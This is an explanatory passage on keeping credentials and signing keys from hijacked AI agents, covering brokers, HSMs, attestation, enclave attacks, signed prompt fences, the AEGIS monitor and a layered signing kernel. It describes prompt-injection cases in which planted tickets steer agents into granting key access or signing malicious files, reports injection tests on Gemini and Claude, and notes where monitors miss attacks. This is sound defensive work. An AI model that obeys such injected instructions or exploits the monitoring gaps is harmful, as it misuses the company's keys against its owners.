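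A secret that enters the model's input can be copied into conversation history, logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). Developers were careless with secrets before they had agents. The paper cites GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, which found 23.8 million in code published on GitHub in 2024, 25% more than the year before. About 4.6% of the 69.6 million public repositories it scanned contained at least one. The count does not show how many still worked.

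A *software vault* releases each credential only to programs that its rules allow. The company can replace a key in one place and keep a record of which programs requested it. But the program that receives the key holds it in memory, where anyone who can read that memory can copy it. Some deployments pass the key to an isolated program and never write it to disk, which prevents theft from the disk but leaves the copy in memory. A vault also gathers many credentials in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their applications, and advised them to replace their credentials.

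A *broker* keeps the credential and makes the authenticated call itself. The agent names a connection, such as the company's GitHub account, and describes its request. The broker adds the access token, sends the request and returns the answer. Some key-management services do the same for private keys. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (Rameshan and Messmer, 2026) examines two of them, Amazon's AWS KMS and the Transit component of HashiCorp Vault, which spare applications from handling raw keys. HashiCorp Vault can also hand over secrets, so it acts as a vault or a broker depending on which function the company uses.

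The last option is a device that performs operations with the key but never releases it. This may be an HSM, a smart card or a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a security chip built into many computers. Such a device can protect only keys that are used entirely inside it, such as signing keys. An access token has to be sent to the service with every request, so a broker is usually the best protection a company can give it.

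| Place | Who can read the credential | Who can cause its use |
|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | The agent, its tools and the machine's administrators | All of these, and anyone with a copy |
| Vault that hands it over | The receiving program, anyone who can read its memory, and possibly the vault's administrators | Any program the vault's rules allow, and anyone with a copy |
| Broker | The broker, and possibly its administrators | The agent, within the broker's rules, and whoever can change those rules |
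| Device | Nobody, if the device generated the key and does not allow export | Any program with a valid session, and whoever can grant one |

The last row assumes that nobody physically breaks into the device or finds a flaw in its software.

A hijacked agent can use the credential in all four cases, but the damage is easier to contain when the attacker has no copy. Suppose the company discovers an attack on its HSM after an hour and closes the agent's session. The attacker keeps only the signatures the agent obtained in that hour, and the module can have a record of each one. If the attacker copied the key from a file, they can keep signing after the session is closed, and the company has no record of those signatures.

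### A test of one broker

Kenney and colleagues tested whether a broker, Corvic Security Vault, keeps credentials from the agent's code. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments in their own account, one with a connection to GitHub and the other with a connection to FRED, an economic data service. They ran both from inside the restricted environment where the product runs an agent's code.

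The team first searched that environment for the credential. None of its 20 environment variables had a name or value that looked like a secret, and none of the 12 common credential files the team looked for existed. The team also tried two internal addresses where programs on Amazon's and Google's cloud machines can normally get credentials, but neither responded within six seconds.

They then tested where the broker would send the credential. A request to GitHub succeeded and returned the account's identity, although the code that made it contained no token. The team also sent requests to *echo services*, websites that return a copy of whatever they receive, and the copies contained no token. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of authentication, as it should have, because the agent had no connection to OpenAI. In total, the team ran 16 checks in seven categories, and all had the expected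 result.

The connection to FRED failed because the broker was configured to put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The team counted this separately as a configuration fault because it exposed nothing. However, without a successful call, the experiment does not show that the broker was attaching a credential at all, which makes the absence of credentials at the echo services less informative. The GitHub experiment, which tried two echo services and one unrelated service, provides stronger evidence that the broker sends credentials only to the right site.

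In these tests, a script ran a fixed list of checks. Nobody attacked the broker or planted instructions to make an agent misuse its connection. The team did not test whether the token might be sent to another address if a permitted site redirects the request there. They also did not verify how the product encrypts stored credentials, separates customers from each other, restricts its administrators or keeps its logs. The results are reasonable evidence that ordinary code in the agent's environment cannot find the token, but they provide little evidence about how the broker would withstand a determined attacker.

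The team's own risk ratings suggest that substantial risk remains after adding the broker. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5, before and after the change. The rating for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, and the rating for prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. The rating for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete a repository can still do so when a broker sends it. These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The team recommends separate credentials for reading and writing, and tokens issued to individual users instead of one shared administrator token. With a read-only token, a hijacked agent could not delete the repository even if the broker forwarded the request.

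### One signature, step by step

Programs normally talk to an HSM through PKCS#11, the interface mentioned earlier. The standards consortium OASIS (2026) approved its version 3.2 as a full standard in July. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025), a committee draft of that version, defines the functions that a program calls to obtain a signature. For the company's release, the steps would be:

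1. The signing service opens a session with the device (`C_OpenSession`) and receives a number that identifies it.
2. The service logs in with a PIN (`C_Login`).
3. It searches for the release key by its label (`C_FindObjects`). The device returns a handle, which might simply be the number 17.
4. It asks to begin a signature with key 17 and a particular algorithm (`C_SignInit`). The device checks that the key's settings allow signing, and refuses if they do not.
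5. It sends the data (`C_Sign`). The device computes the signature and returns it.
6. The service logs out and closes the session.

The handle is useless to a thief because, as Sambrook and Sovio note, it has no meaning outside the session. The PIN and the open session are much more valuable. A login covers all of a program's sessions with the device, so any code running inside the signing service after step 2 can request a signature.

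The company should therefore run the signing service as a separate program and give the agent no access to the PIN or the PKCS#11 library. An agent that can run arbitrary commands on a machine with both could open its own session with the hardware module and bypass the policy code.

Depending on the algorithm chosen in step 4, the service sends the device either the whole file to hash or a precomputed hash. Sending the whole file ensures that the device hashes exactly what it received, but does not help it verify that the file is the right release.

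### Permissions on a key

A PKCS#11 device stores a set of *attributes* with each key and checks them when a program tries to use the key. The table lists the most important attributes, with a sensible setting of each for the company's release key.

| Attribute | Effect when true | Release key |
|---|---|---|
| `CKA_SENSITIVE` | The device will not reveal the key in readable form | True |
| `CKA_EXTRACTABLE` | The key may leave the device in encrypted form | False |
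| `CKA_SIGN` | The key can make signatures | True |
| `CKA_DECRYPT` | The key can decrypt data | False |
| `CKA_UNWRAP` | The key can decrypt other keys for import | False |
| `CKA_ALWAYS_AUTHENTICATE` | The device requires the PIN for every use | Depends on who enters the PIN |

A further attribute, `CKA_ALLOWED_MECHANISMS`, lists the algorithms that a program may use with the key. The company could limit it to one signature algorithm.

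A sensitive key can still leave the device in encrypted form if it is extractable. Administrators sometimes need to move a key to a second device or back it up, so PKCS#11 lets one key encrypt another for transport, which is called *wrapping*. Anyone who has the wrapping key can then decrypt the wrapped key. A program can make a key sensitive or stop it being extractable, but cannot undo either change on that key.

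These settings protect a key only from the moment it has them. Suppose the company's release key was in a file for two years before an administrator imported it into an HSM and made it non-extractable. The device will never release its copy, but old backups and laptops may still hold others. PKCS#11 therefore records a key's history in attributes that the device sets itself and programs cannot. `CKA_LOCAL` is true only if the device generated the key, or copied it from one that it had generated. `CKA_ALWAYS_SENSITIVE` and `CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE` show whether the key has had the protective settings all along. Sambrook and Sovio accordingly reserve their strongest guarantee for keys generated on the device. (A customer who wants proof of this history needs a signed statement from the hardware, which is a job for attestation.)

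A key that can never leave its device is lost if the device fails. The company may accept this for a release key and create a new one, although customers' computers would then need the new public key. If a key decrypts years of stored records, the company will probably want a wrapped copy on a second module.

Requiring the PIN each time an agent uses a key adds protection only if a person, or a separate service with its own rules, enters the PIN. If the signing service has the PIN in its configuration and supplies it automatically, it will enter the correct PIN 50 times for 50 signatures. A person entering the PIN also needs to know which file the signature is for, and most HSMs have no screen to show this. PKCS#11 has an error code for a signature request that the user has rejected, so a device with a display and a button could let someone refuse.

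### Permitted commands in dangerous combinations

Jolyon Clulow showed in 2003, in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, that a program could sometimes extract a key marked as sensitive from its device in readable form, which many people at the time assumed was impossible. The program did this by combining commands that were each permitted on their own. The attacks worked largely because some keys had more than one role, and the device checked each command separately without checking what earlier ones had produced.

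In 2010 Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues built a program that searched automatically for such combinations, and used it to extract keys from devices then on sale.

The standard had meanwhile gained some defences. Cryptsoft's *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, an online copy of version 2.20 from 2004, includes three private-key attributes missing from Cryptsoft's copy of the earlier version 2.11. One requires the PIN for each use. Another, `CKA_WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED`, lets a key leave the device only under a wrapping key marked as trusted. Only the *security officer*, the user who sets up the device, can mark a key this way, so a program with an ordinary login cannot create its own wrapping key and use it to export the release key.

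The third is the unwrap template, a list of settings that the device applies to every key imported with a particular wrapping key. An administrator can use it to prevent an imported key from receiving a dangerous combination of roles. A corresponding wrap template restricts which keys may leave the device. Version 3.2 also has authenticated wrapping functions, which let the receiving device detect whether anyone altered a wrapped key in transit. In 2016, OASIS's *PKCS11 wrapping with templates v2* proposed that a wrapped key should carry its attributes with it, so that it could arrive with the same restrictions.

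Some vendors added their own controls. Thales' *PKCS #11 Attributes* describes an export permission that works like the ordinary wrapping permission, except that only the security officer may grant it. Entrust translates PKCS#11 attributes into access-control lists on its nShield modules, so an administrator checking exactly what a key can do should read those lists as well.

These protections help only if someone turns them on. Trusted-only wrapping is off by default in version 3.2, and Alibaba Cloud lists the same default for its cloud HSM. The simplest protection for the company's release key is to prohibit export. If a key has to be extractable, the administrator should turn on trusted-only wrapping and use each wrapping key only for wrapping.

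### Administrators and key policies

Administrators decide who may use each key, replace it when necessary and eventually delete it. The module accepts changes from any authorised administrator account, so an attacker who controls one may not need to steal the key. Suppose an attacker plants a ticket asking the company's agent to let a "backup build service" use the release key. If the agent complies and its account can edit the key's policy, the attacker's service can then request signatures without involving the agent again.

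*Separation of duties* means giving the power to manage a key and the power to use it to different people or programs. PKCS#11 has a basic form of this: the security officer sets up the device and the user's PIN but cannot use private keys. In AWS KMS, a company can name some people as a key's administrators and others as its users, but an administrator who may edit the policy can usually add their own account to the users, which weakens the separation. The agent should have neither the right to edit policies nor a tool for doing so. Sambrook and Sovio likewise keep operator tools, such as the one that registers a file's hash, off the list of tools their agent can call.

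Requiring approval from several people makes a single stolen account less useful. Suppose there are five administrators, and each has a 1% chance of having their account taken over in a given year. If any one of them can change the policy, the chance that an attacker can do so is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If two must agree, the attacker needs at least two accounts, and the chance falls to

1 − 0.99^5 − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99^4 ≈ 0.1%.

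This is about 50 times lower, but only if the accounts fail independently. If all five administrators use the same login service, an attacker who breaks into that service gets all five accounts. A second approver also adds little protection if both approvers confirm every request out of habit.

Official guidance now covers more than the key itself. When NIST, the US standards institute, announced the fifth revision of its key-management guidance, it highlighted new discussions of access control, identity checks and inventories of keys and certificates. An inventory helps a company find and withdraw keys that would otherwise be forgotten. NIST also stressed protecting *metadata*, the information stored with a key, such as its owner and permitted uses. Changing a key's list of permitted users can be as harmful as copying the key.

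Barker and Barker (2025) have since proposed a sixth revision of *Recommendation for Key Management*. The changes they list include new signature algorithms designed to resist quantum computers and separate discussions of keys for storing other keys and keys for exchanging them.

### Replacing and deleting keys

Rotation means replacing a key with a new one, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen copy. But if the company starts signing with a new key before customers' computers have the new public key, those computers will reject genuine releases. PKCS#11 lets an administrator record start and end dates for a key, but the device does not enforce them. An expired key will keep signing until the company's own software checks the date or an administrator disables the key.

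Rotation will become harder over the next decade. Rameshan and Messmer report that NIST plans to deprecate older signature algorithms of 112-bit strength by 2030 and disallow them by 2035. These include RSA with 2,048-bit keys, which is still common. They examined six widely used interfaces, including PKCS#11, AWS KMS and Vault Transit, and found none that can move an existing key to a different algorithm, although Vault Transit can rotate a key within the same one. The company will have to create a new key and change any code that specifies the old algorithm. Some programs may also need larger fields, because a public key takes 1,952 bytes in ML-DSA-65, one of the new algorithms, and only 32 in Ed25519, a popular current one.

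Deleting a key is the hardest administrator's mistake to repair, because without a backup, everything encrypted with that key becomes unreadable. Deleting a signing key does less damage. The company can't make new signatures with it, but anyone with the public key can still verify old ones. The PKCS#11 command that destroys a key takes effect at once, unless somebody has marked the key as indestructible. Cloud services often add a delay. In AWS KMS, administrators must choose a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which the key can't be used. Any program that still needs the key therefore fails while there is still time to cancel the deletion.

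### Logs

A log of each signature and policy change helps a company find out what happened, provided that an attacker cannot alter it. Sambrook and Sovio's prototype writes an ordinary log without this protection, and they advise adding it in real use. One method is a *hash chain*, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entry *i*).

In a hash-chained log, changing or removing an old entry changes every later hash. An attacker who controls the logging software could recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly send the latest hash to a system the attacker cannot reach. The administrators who manage the keys should not be able to delete the logs.

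As the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example showed, a log entry made under a trusted identity can look legitimate even when the action was not. Comparing the log with other records can help. If the HSM made 31 signatures with the release key in a month when the company published 30 releases, someone should investigate the extra one. If the signing service sent the HSM only hashes, the log will at best contain the hash of the unknown file, and investigators will need to find a copy of the file to learn what the key signed.

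## Attestation: proving which software is running

A hardware module will sign for any program that can reach it and has the PIN. The company therefore wants only its own signing service to have the PIN, not a modified copy that an intruder has installed. *Attestation* lets a machine prove which software it is running before anyone sends it a secret. It usually works with a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or *enclave*, an area of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read.

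On an ordinary server, an administrator can read the memory of every program. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to keep data private and computation correct even when an attacker fully controls the surrounding system, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the memory of a whole virtual machine. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves rely on the *hypervisor*, the software that divides a server into virtual machines, to isolate an enclave's processor cores and memory. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, an enclave has no permanent storage, login or outside network connection. It can communicate only with its *parent*, the virtual machine that started it, and the parent's administrators cannot see inside the enclave.

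A customer of Nitro Enclaves has to trust AWS, which runs the hypervisor and signs the attestations. Intel's and AMD's designs are also meant to protect customers from the cloud provider, which is harder.

### From measurement to secret

Attestation starts with a *measurement*, a hash of the software that the machine computes before running it. The machine keeps measurements in registers that software can add to but cannot set to a value of its choice:

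*R*(new) = H(*R*(old) ‖ data)

Here ‖ means that one string follows the other. Each register starts at zero, so its final value depends on everything added to it and on the order. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* gives the calculation for one register as the SHA-384 hash of 48 zero bytes followed by the name of the parent's *role*, which determines its permissions. A Nitro enclave has six measurements:

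| Register | What AWS hashes | What the company can require with it |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The enclave image file | One exact build |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and start-up files | One kernel |
| PCR2 | The application | One version of the application |
| PCR3 | The parent's role | A parent with the right permissions |
| PCR4 | The parent's identifier | One particular parent |
| PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image | Any image signed with that certificate |

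The hypervisor then signs a document containing these values. Before releasing a secret, a service checks the signature and the certificates linking it to AWS's root certificate, as AWS's *Verifying the root of trust* describes. It also compares the measurements with those the company recorded when it built the image.

An intruder could present a copy of an old, genuine document. The service can guard against this by sending a *nonce*, a random number that the enclave must include in the signed document, and rejecting any document that contains the wrong number.

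If all the checks pass, the service encrypts the secret with a public key from the document. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so the parent can pass on the reply but cannot read it.

### A PIN for one approved program

Suppose the company runs its signing service in an enclave and uses AWS KMS to control who gets the HSM's PIN. Adapted from AWS's instructions, the steps would be:

1. An administrator creates a key in KMS and asks for a *data key*, which KMS returns in both readable and encrypted form.
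2. The administrator encrypts the PIN with the readable data key, deletes that key, and stores the encrypted PIN beside the encrypted data key.
3. The administrator builds the enclave image and adds its measurements to the policy of the KMS key.
4. When the signing service starts, it creates a key pair and gets an attestation document that includes the public key.
5. It sends KMS the document and the encrypted data key, and asks KMS to decrypt the key.
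6. KMS checks the document's signature and compares the measurements with the policy. If they match, it encrypts the data key for the enclave and leaves the field for a readable answer empty.
7. The signing service decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the PIN.

The important part of the policy, with shortened values, would be:

```
"Effect": "Allow",
"Principal": { "AWS": "…:role/release-signer" },
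"Action": "kms:Decrypt",
"Condition": { "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
  "kms:RecipientAttestation:PCR0": "7fb5c55b…"
} }
```

If an intruder changes one byte of the signing service, PCR0 changes and this rule no longer allows decryption. A request without an attestation document also fails. KMS does not use the nonce, according to AWS's *Get the NitroTPM Attestation Document*, a guide to similar attestation for ordinary virtual machines. An intruder could therefore try sending KMS an old document, but only the enclave that created the document could read any reply.

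The company cannot apply the same condition to signing, because the five operations that AWS lists as supporting it only decrypt data, derive shared secrets, or generate keys and random numbers. The company could instead store the release key in encrypted form and have KMS release it to the enclave, but the key would then be in the enclave's memory, where a flaw in the signing service might expose it. Releasing only the PIN keeps the key in the HSM.

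Other parts of the policy can undo this protection. If the company creates a KMS key without writing a policy, AWS supplies a default that gives the company's account full access. Administrators can then grant decryption rights through separate permission rules that don't require attestation. Anyone who can edit the policy can also replace the approved measurement with that of their own program.

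PCR0 changes with every new build, so the company would have to edit the policy each time. AWS recommends using PCR3 and PCR8 together for flexibility, because these stay the same as long as the role and signing certificate do. But the policy then also accepts old images with known flaws. Worse, if the agent can have files signed with that certificate's key, a planted ticket might lead it to sign a malicious enclave image, and KMS would release the PIN to that image on any machine with the right role. The certificate should have its own key, which the agent cannot use.

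Enclaves started in debug mode produce attestation documents in which every measurement is zero. AWS says these documents cannot be used for attestation. A company that writes its own checking code has to reject them, because the measurements are identical for all debug enclaves.

### Model servers and graphics processors

Large models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. An enclave that covers only the main processor would leave users' prompts and the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, exposed on the GPU. AWS does not support Nitro Enclaves on its machines with Nvidia's B200 GPUs.

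Nvidia's newer data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that supports attestation. The GPU produces its own signed measurements, which software in a confidential virtual machine on the main processor can check. The GPU and the virtual machine then encrypt the data that passes between them. A model developer could send encrypted weights to somebody else's data centre and release the decryption key only to approved server software. A hospital could also check a model server before sending it patient records.

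The GPU's attestation is only as reliable as the virtual machine's. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek found that breaking the virtual machine's attestation also broke the GPU's, because Nvidia's system uses virtual machines as its trust anchor. They could run work on an unprotected GPU while attestation still passed.

### Physical attacks on enclave memory

Those researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, called their attack TEE.fail. It followed two others published in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM. In all three, attackers with physical access to a server place a small device between the memory and the motherboard. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe encrypted memory, but attackers can use repeated patterns in it to work out some of the contents. Battering RAM interferes with memory addresses and can also change data. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with DDR4 memory,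 while TEE.fail works on current servers with DDR5. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as cheap and simple but notes that the attacker must also take over the operating system's kernel.

The most serious result is the theft of attestation keys, which Intel acknowledges is possible with WireTap and Battering RAM. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation that approved software is running in an enclave. The signature is genuine and the measurements match, so a remote service that checks only those would release the secret.

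Intel and AMD both say that physical attacks fall outside what they promised. Intel says that WireTap and Battering RAM are outside the scope of its memory encryption's protection. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations for TEE.fail. It gave the same answer to researchers from Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes for another attack that requires physical access, even though it considered that attack out of scope too. Vendors can therefore sometimes address attacks that they exclude.

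A malicious cloud provider may be able to attack its customers without opening the server. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw that let a malicious host read confidential memory and forge AMD's attestation reports by altering the motherboard's firmware. AMD's threat model treats that firmware as untrusted because cloud providers control it, so AMD's protections were supposed to withstand this attack. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google inferred private data from a confidential virtual machine by observing its use of shared parts of the processor. Intel says in its response, *TDXRay* (2026), that developers of the software inside the machine can prevent this by following Intel's programming guidance. A measurement identifies the software but does not show whether its developers followed that guidance.

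Enclaves therefore protect better against remote intruders and the company's own administrators than against whoever has physical possession of the server. The company should find out who operates the hardware and where, because it can't learn either from a matching measurement.

### The parts of an agent that can be measured

PCR0 covers everything in a Nitro enclave's image file, but not files that the agent loads later. The measured program can hash each later file and stop if the hash differs from one stored in the image, or it can put the hashes in the attestation document's field for additional data and let the remote service compare them. That field holds up to 1,024 bytes, enough for 21 SHA-384 hashes. The hypervisor signs whatever the program puts there, so these hashes are trustworthy only if the program computes and reports them correctly.

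| Part | Practical way to measure it | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash the files when loading them | The output, which depends on the input |
| System prompt | Include it in the image | The rest of the text the model reads |
| Tool definitions | Hash the reviewed versions | The behaviour of a tool that runs elsewhere |
| Policy files | Include them in the image | Records that the policy looks up, such as the inventory |

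Hashing a model's weights is feasible. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 54 gigabytes, so hashing it at one gigabyte per second would take just under a minute. Tickets, emails and search results can also be hashed, but the company has no expected hashes to compare the results with.

Suppose every part matches, and the agent then reads the outsider's ticket and requests a certificate that includes the outsider's machine. A new attestation would still pass, because the weights, system prompt, tool definitions and policy files are unchanged. Attestation can prove that this is the agent the company approved, but an unmodified agent can still follow an injected instruction.

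Measuring the policy code is more useful, because the code's result does not depend on how persuasive a ticket is. If KMS releases the PIN only to an enclave that contains both the signing service and the policy code, a hijacked agent cannot get a signature by starting a version of the service with the checks removed. The policy may still be too permissive, as the certificate rule was when it accepted test-04.

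### Signed prompts and tool definitions

Operators can also use signatures to mark where each piece of a prompt came from. Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, proposes enclosing every segment in a *fence*, a pair of markers with a label and a signature. The label gives the segment's type (instructions, content or data), its trust rating and optionally its source and time. For content *C* and label *M*, the signature is

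*σ* = Sign(private key, H(*C* ‖ *M*)).

A gateway verifies every signature before the prompt reaches the model and rejects the whole prompt if any signature is invalid. The company's software would label the system prompt "trusted" and the ticket "untrusted". An outsider could type a fake closing marker and then a "trusted" segment into the ticket, but could not produce a valid signature for that segment.

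The signature protects the origin and wording of each segment, but the model still has to treat untrusted segments as data. Current models haven't been trained on what these fences mean, so Peh added instructions to each prompt telling the model to ignore commands in untrusted segments.

He tested this by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate restaurant reviews from 1 to 5. Half of the reviews contained a planted note asking for a rating of 100. Without fences, the attack succeeded in 119 of 150 attempts against Gemini and 141 of 150 against Claude. With fences and instructions, it never succeeded in 300 attempts. Creating and checking the fences took about 2.2 milliseconds per request, which is negligible next to a model's response time of around five seconds.

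The result is encouraging but does not show that the signatures helped. Peh did not test the same labels and instructions without signatures, and the models never checked a signature. The added instructions probably explain the whole improvement. But in AgentDyn, two defences that also relied on reminders or markers failed to stop most attacks. Peh used only one simple kind of attack and did not adapt it to the fences.

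He tested forgery separately, with a single fake fence, which the gateway rejected. If one program assembles the whole prompt, it could stop this attack without cryptography by replacing the characters in the ticket that form a marker. Signatures are more useful when text passes through several systems before reaching the gateway, because the gateway can detect a label that somebody changed along the way. But the published procedure does not check a segment's age or its place in the prompt, so a genuine instruction from an old conversation would still pass.

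A tool's publisher could sign its description in the same way. The agent's software would then reject a description that an intruder had altered. If it also stored the hash of the version the company reviewed, it would reject later changes by the publisher. Neither check would show that the reviewed description was harmless or that the tool matched it.

The labels can protect the system without relying on the model's cooperation only if code outside the model uses them, for example as the starting point for taint tracking.

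### Signed evidence of behaviour

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) applies the word attestation to an agent's actions. The paper deals with high-performance computers, where many research groups share storage and processors. A hijacked agent there has all of its user's permissions, and can send data out through its encrypted connection to the language model because the cluster has to allow that connection.

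The AEGIS system gives each agent a signed profile of permitted behaviour, linked to its job on the cluster. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, limits its data and running time, and restricts its exchanges with other agents. Users can write the profile themselves, start from a template, or have a language model derive it from the task. Profiles derived by a language model need human review.

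On each computer, a small program in the operating system's kernel records when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to the network or starts other programs. Once a second, AEGIS signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also looks for patterns across agents, such as one agent writing a file that another soon reads. Depending on the violation, AEGIS can slow the job down, remove its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials. This follows the *zero-trust* principle of continuing to check a program after it has logged in.

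The team built AEGIS and tested it on one 256-core machine against four kinds of attack: instructions planted in shared storage, instructions left in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents cooperating to remove data. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, typically after half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval. The verifier used less than 0.06% of processor time. In a worst-case test of the kernel program alone, opening files took 24% longer and reading them 28% longer.

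The team also replayed the attacks against simpler defences. Monitoring for data leaks, auditing file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks, and analysing each agent's behaviour separately detected none. When the researchers removed AEGIS's four specialised checks one at a time, each removal let exactly one attack through. One of these checks, a list of known injection phrases, is off by default, and without it AEGIS caught three of the four attacks. The close match between checks and attacks suggests that AEGIS would do less well against attacks designed by somebody else. AEGIS raised no false alarms on 42 harmless actions, but by the 3/*n* rule the true rate could still be as high as about 7%.

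AEGIS detects a violation after it has happened. In tests, between 50 and 519 bytes left the machine before detection, which is very little of a research dataset but enough for a 32-byte Ed25519 private key. The test attacks sent little data, and a connection of one gigabit per second could carry about 60 megabytes in half a second. Checking every tenth of a second cut the detection delay to 50 milliseconds, but Li, Niu and colleagues acknowledge that some resources may need a check before the action.

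AEGIS also relies on an uncompromised kernel, monitoring program and job scheduler. Hardware attestation could show that a machine started with the approved kernel and monitor, but would not rule out a later break-in through a flaw in either.

A profile for the company's signing agent would have to permit connections to the signing service. A request to sign the outsider's file uses the same connection and sends the same number of bytes as a request to sign the release, so AEGIS might well detect nothing wrong.

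## A signing agent behind five layers: design and test results

To stop a request to sign the wrong file, some part of the system has to compare that file with the one the operator wanted signed. Sambrook and Sovio built a signing system around that comparison and described it in an August 2026 preprint. Their program, the Agent Kernel, sits between an agent and a hardware keystore and puts each signing request through five layers: identity, session, fixed checks, a language model acting as judge, and the hardware itself.

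### The route to the key

The agent reaches the kernel through MCP and has six tools. It can list keys, read local files, fetch web pages, and sign a file, an email or a Git commit (a recorded change to source code). The operator's software has four more tools, which the agent cannot call. They open the session, set its context, register a hash and approve a waiting request.

Before the agent starts work, a service called the Provider looks up its credentials in a registry that the operator has filled in. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement for agents on different people's devices. In that design, each user registers their agents under a verified identity and decides which other agents may contact them.

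The agent and the Provider then agree on a session key by *Diffie–Hellman exchange*, which lets two parties create a shared secret over a public connection. In its original form, one side picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a*, the other picks *b* and sends *g*^*b*, and both compute

(*g*^*b*)^*a* = (*g*^*a*)^*b* = *g*^(*ab*).

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a very large prime, so an eavesdropper who has only the two public values cannot practically compute the result. The kernel uses a newer version of the same idea. The Provider uses each of its key pairs for only one session, so an attacker cannot replay a recorded exchange.

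The Provider encrypts an access token with the session key. The token contains the agent's identity, the tools it may use, the number of signing calls it may make, an expiry time and the engineer's exact prompt. Each later call must carry this token and a code that only a program with the session key can compute. Sessions in the tests allowed 15 signing calls and lasted five minutes. The kernel stores the prompt before the agent reads anything, so later checks do not have to rely on the agent's account of what the engineer wanted.

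All of this assumes an honest Provider. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) showed in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* that a compromised Provider could admit users without verifying their identity and allow contacts that the rules forbid. They tried running several copies of the Provider that must agree on each decision, but this cut its capacity to about 1% of the original for the most common requests. Monitoring and auditing kept about 95% and 85% of its capacity, but they can only detect most attacks, not prevent them. In the signing system, an intruder who controlled the Provider could presumably issue a valid token to their own agent. The registered hash would still limit what that agent could sign, unless the intruder could also register hashes.

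The kernel then runs the fixed checks. It verifies that the token permits the tool, that the session has calls left, and that the file's hash matches the registered one. It also tracks taint, so once the agent has fetched a web page, every later signing request in that session goes to a person. Reading a local file does not taint the session, because Sambrook and Sovio assume that the operator controls those files. This assumption is weak, since the planted instructions in their own tests were in local files. Taint tracking therefore probably contributed little to the results. An agent that could write files would also be able to save a web page and read it back as an untainted local file, so the kernel gives it no tool for writing.

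The judge is Selene Mini, a small language model that runs on the operator's machine. It receives the stored prompt and the kernel's short description of the call, which includes the file's name. Like the exchange classifier in Claude Code, it does not receive the agent's explanation. It also does not receive the file's contents. It returns "approve", "unsure" or "block".

A request reaches the hardware without human involvement only if the judge approves it, the session is untainted and the operator has registered a matching hash. The kernel then requests a signature from the device through PKCS#11 and returns only the signature to the agent.

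### A finished patch and an unwritten fix

Suppose a coding agent has to sign a patch that a colleague has already reviewed. The operator can then use a commitment check. The operator's software registers the patch's hash, *c* = H(*m*), before the agent starts, and the kernel signs a file *m*′ only if

H(*m*′) = *c*.

With SHA-256, an attacker would have to try about 2^256 files to find a different one that passes the check. The check would also stop an agent that picked the wrong file by mistake, and it takes less than a millisecond.

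Payment law has a similar rule. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that European regulations require the code that approves a remote payment to be linked to the amount and payee shown to the payer. Changing either one invalidates the code. Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending their check to payments in a similar way, with the operator registering the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

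The hash covers the file but not the key, so an agent tricked into signing the right file with the wrong key would presumably pass this check. Most of the test tasks let the agent use any available key. A company with separate keys for test builds and public releases should therefore also limit which key each session can use.

Git commits need special handling because a complete commit includes the time and the hash of the previous commit, which nobody can know in advance. The kernel therefore signs a fixed text made from the hash of the source files and the commit message. The operator can register the hash of that text beforehand, but Git cannot verify the resulting signature. Sambrook and Sovio leave this problem to whoever deploys the system. A version that produces signatures Git accepts would probably have to compare the source files and message with the registered hash, then sign the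 complete commit.

If the engineer asks the agent to find a bug, fix it and sign the fix, there is no hash to register, so the kernel sends every signing request to a person, even if the judge has approved it. The operator can turn this rule off, but Sambrook and Sovio say it must stay on in production.

They compare their system with a simpler one, an HSM with a person who approves every signature. Their system removes the approvals altogether for the finished patch, but it is hardly better for the unwritten fix, because a person still has to approve every request that the judge has not blocked. In many cases, a company could turn an unwritten fix into a finished patch by having one session write it and another sign it against the registered hash. In between, a colleague would review the code like any other change, with no agent waiting for an answer.

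### The main test

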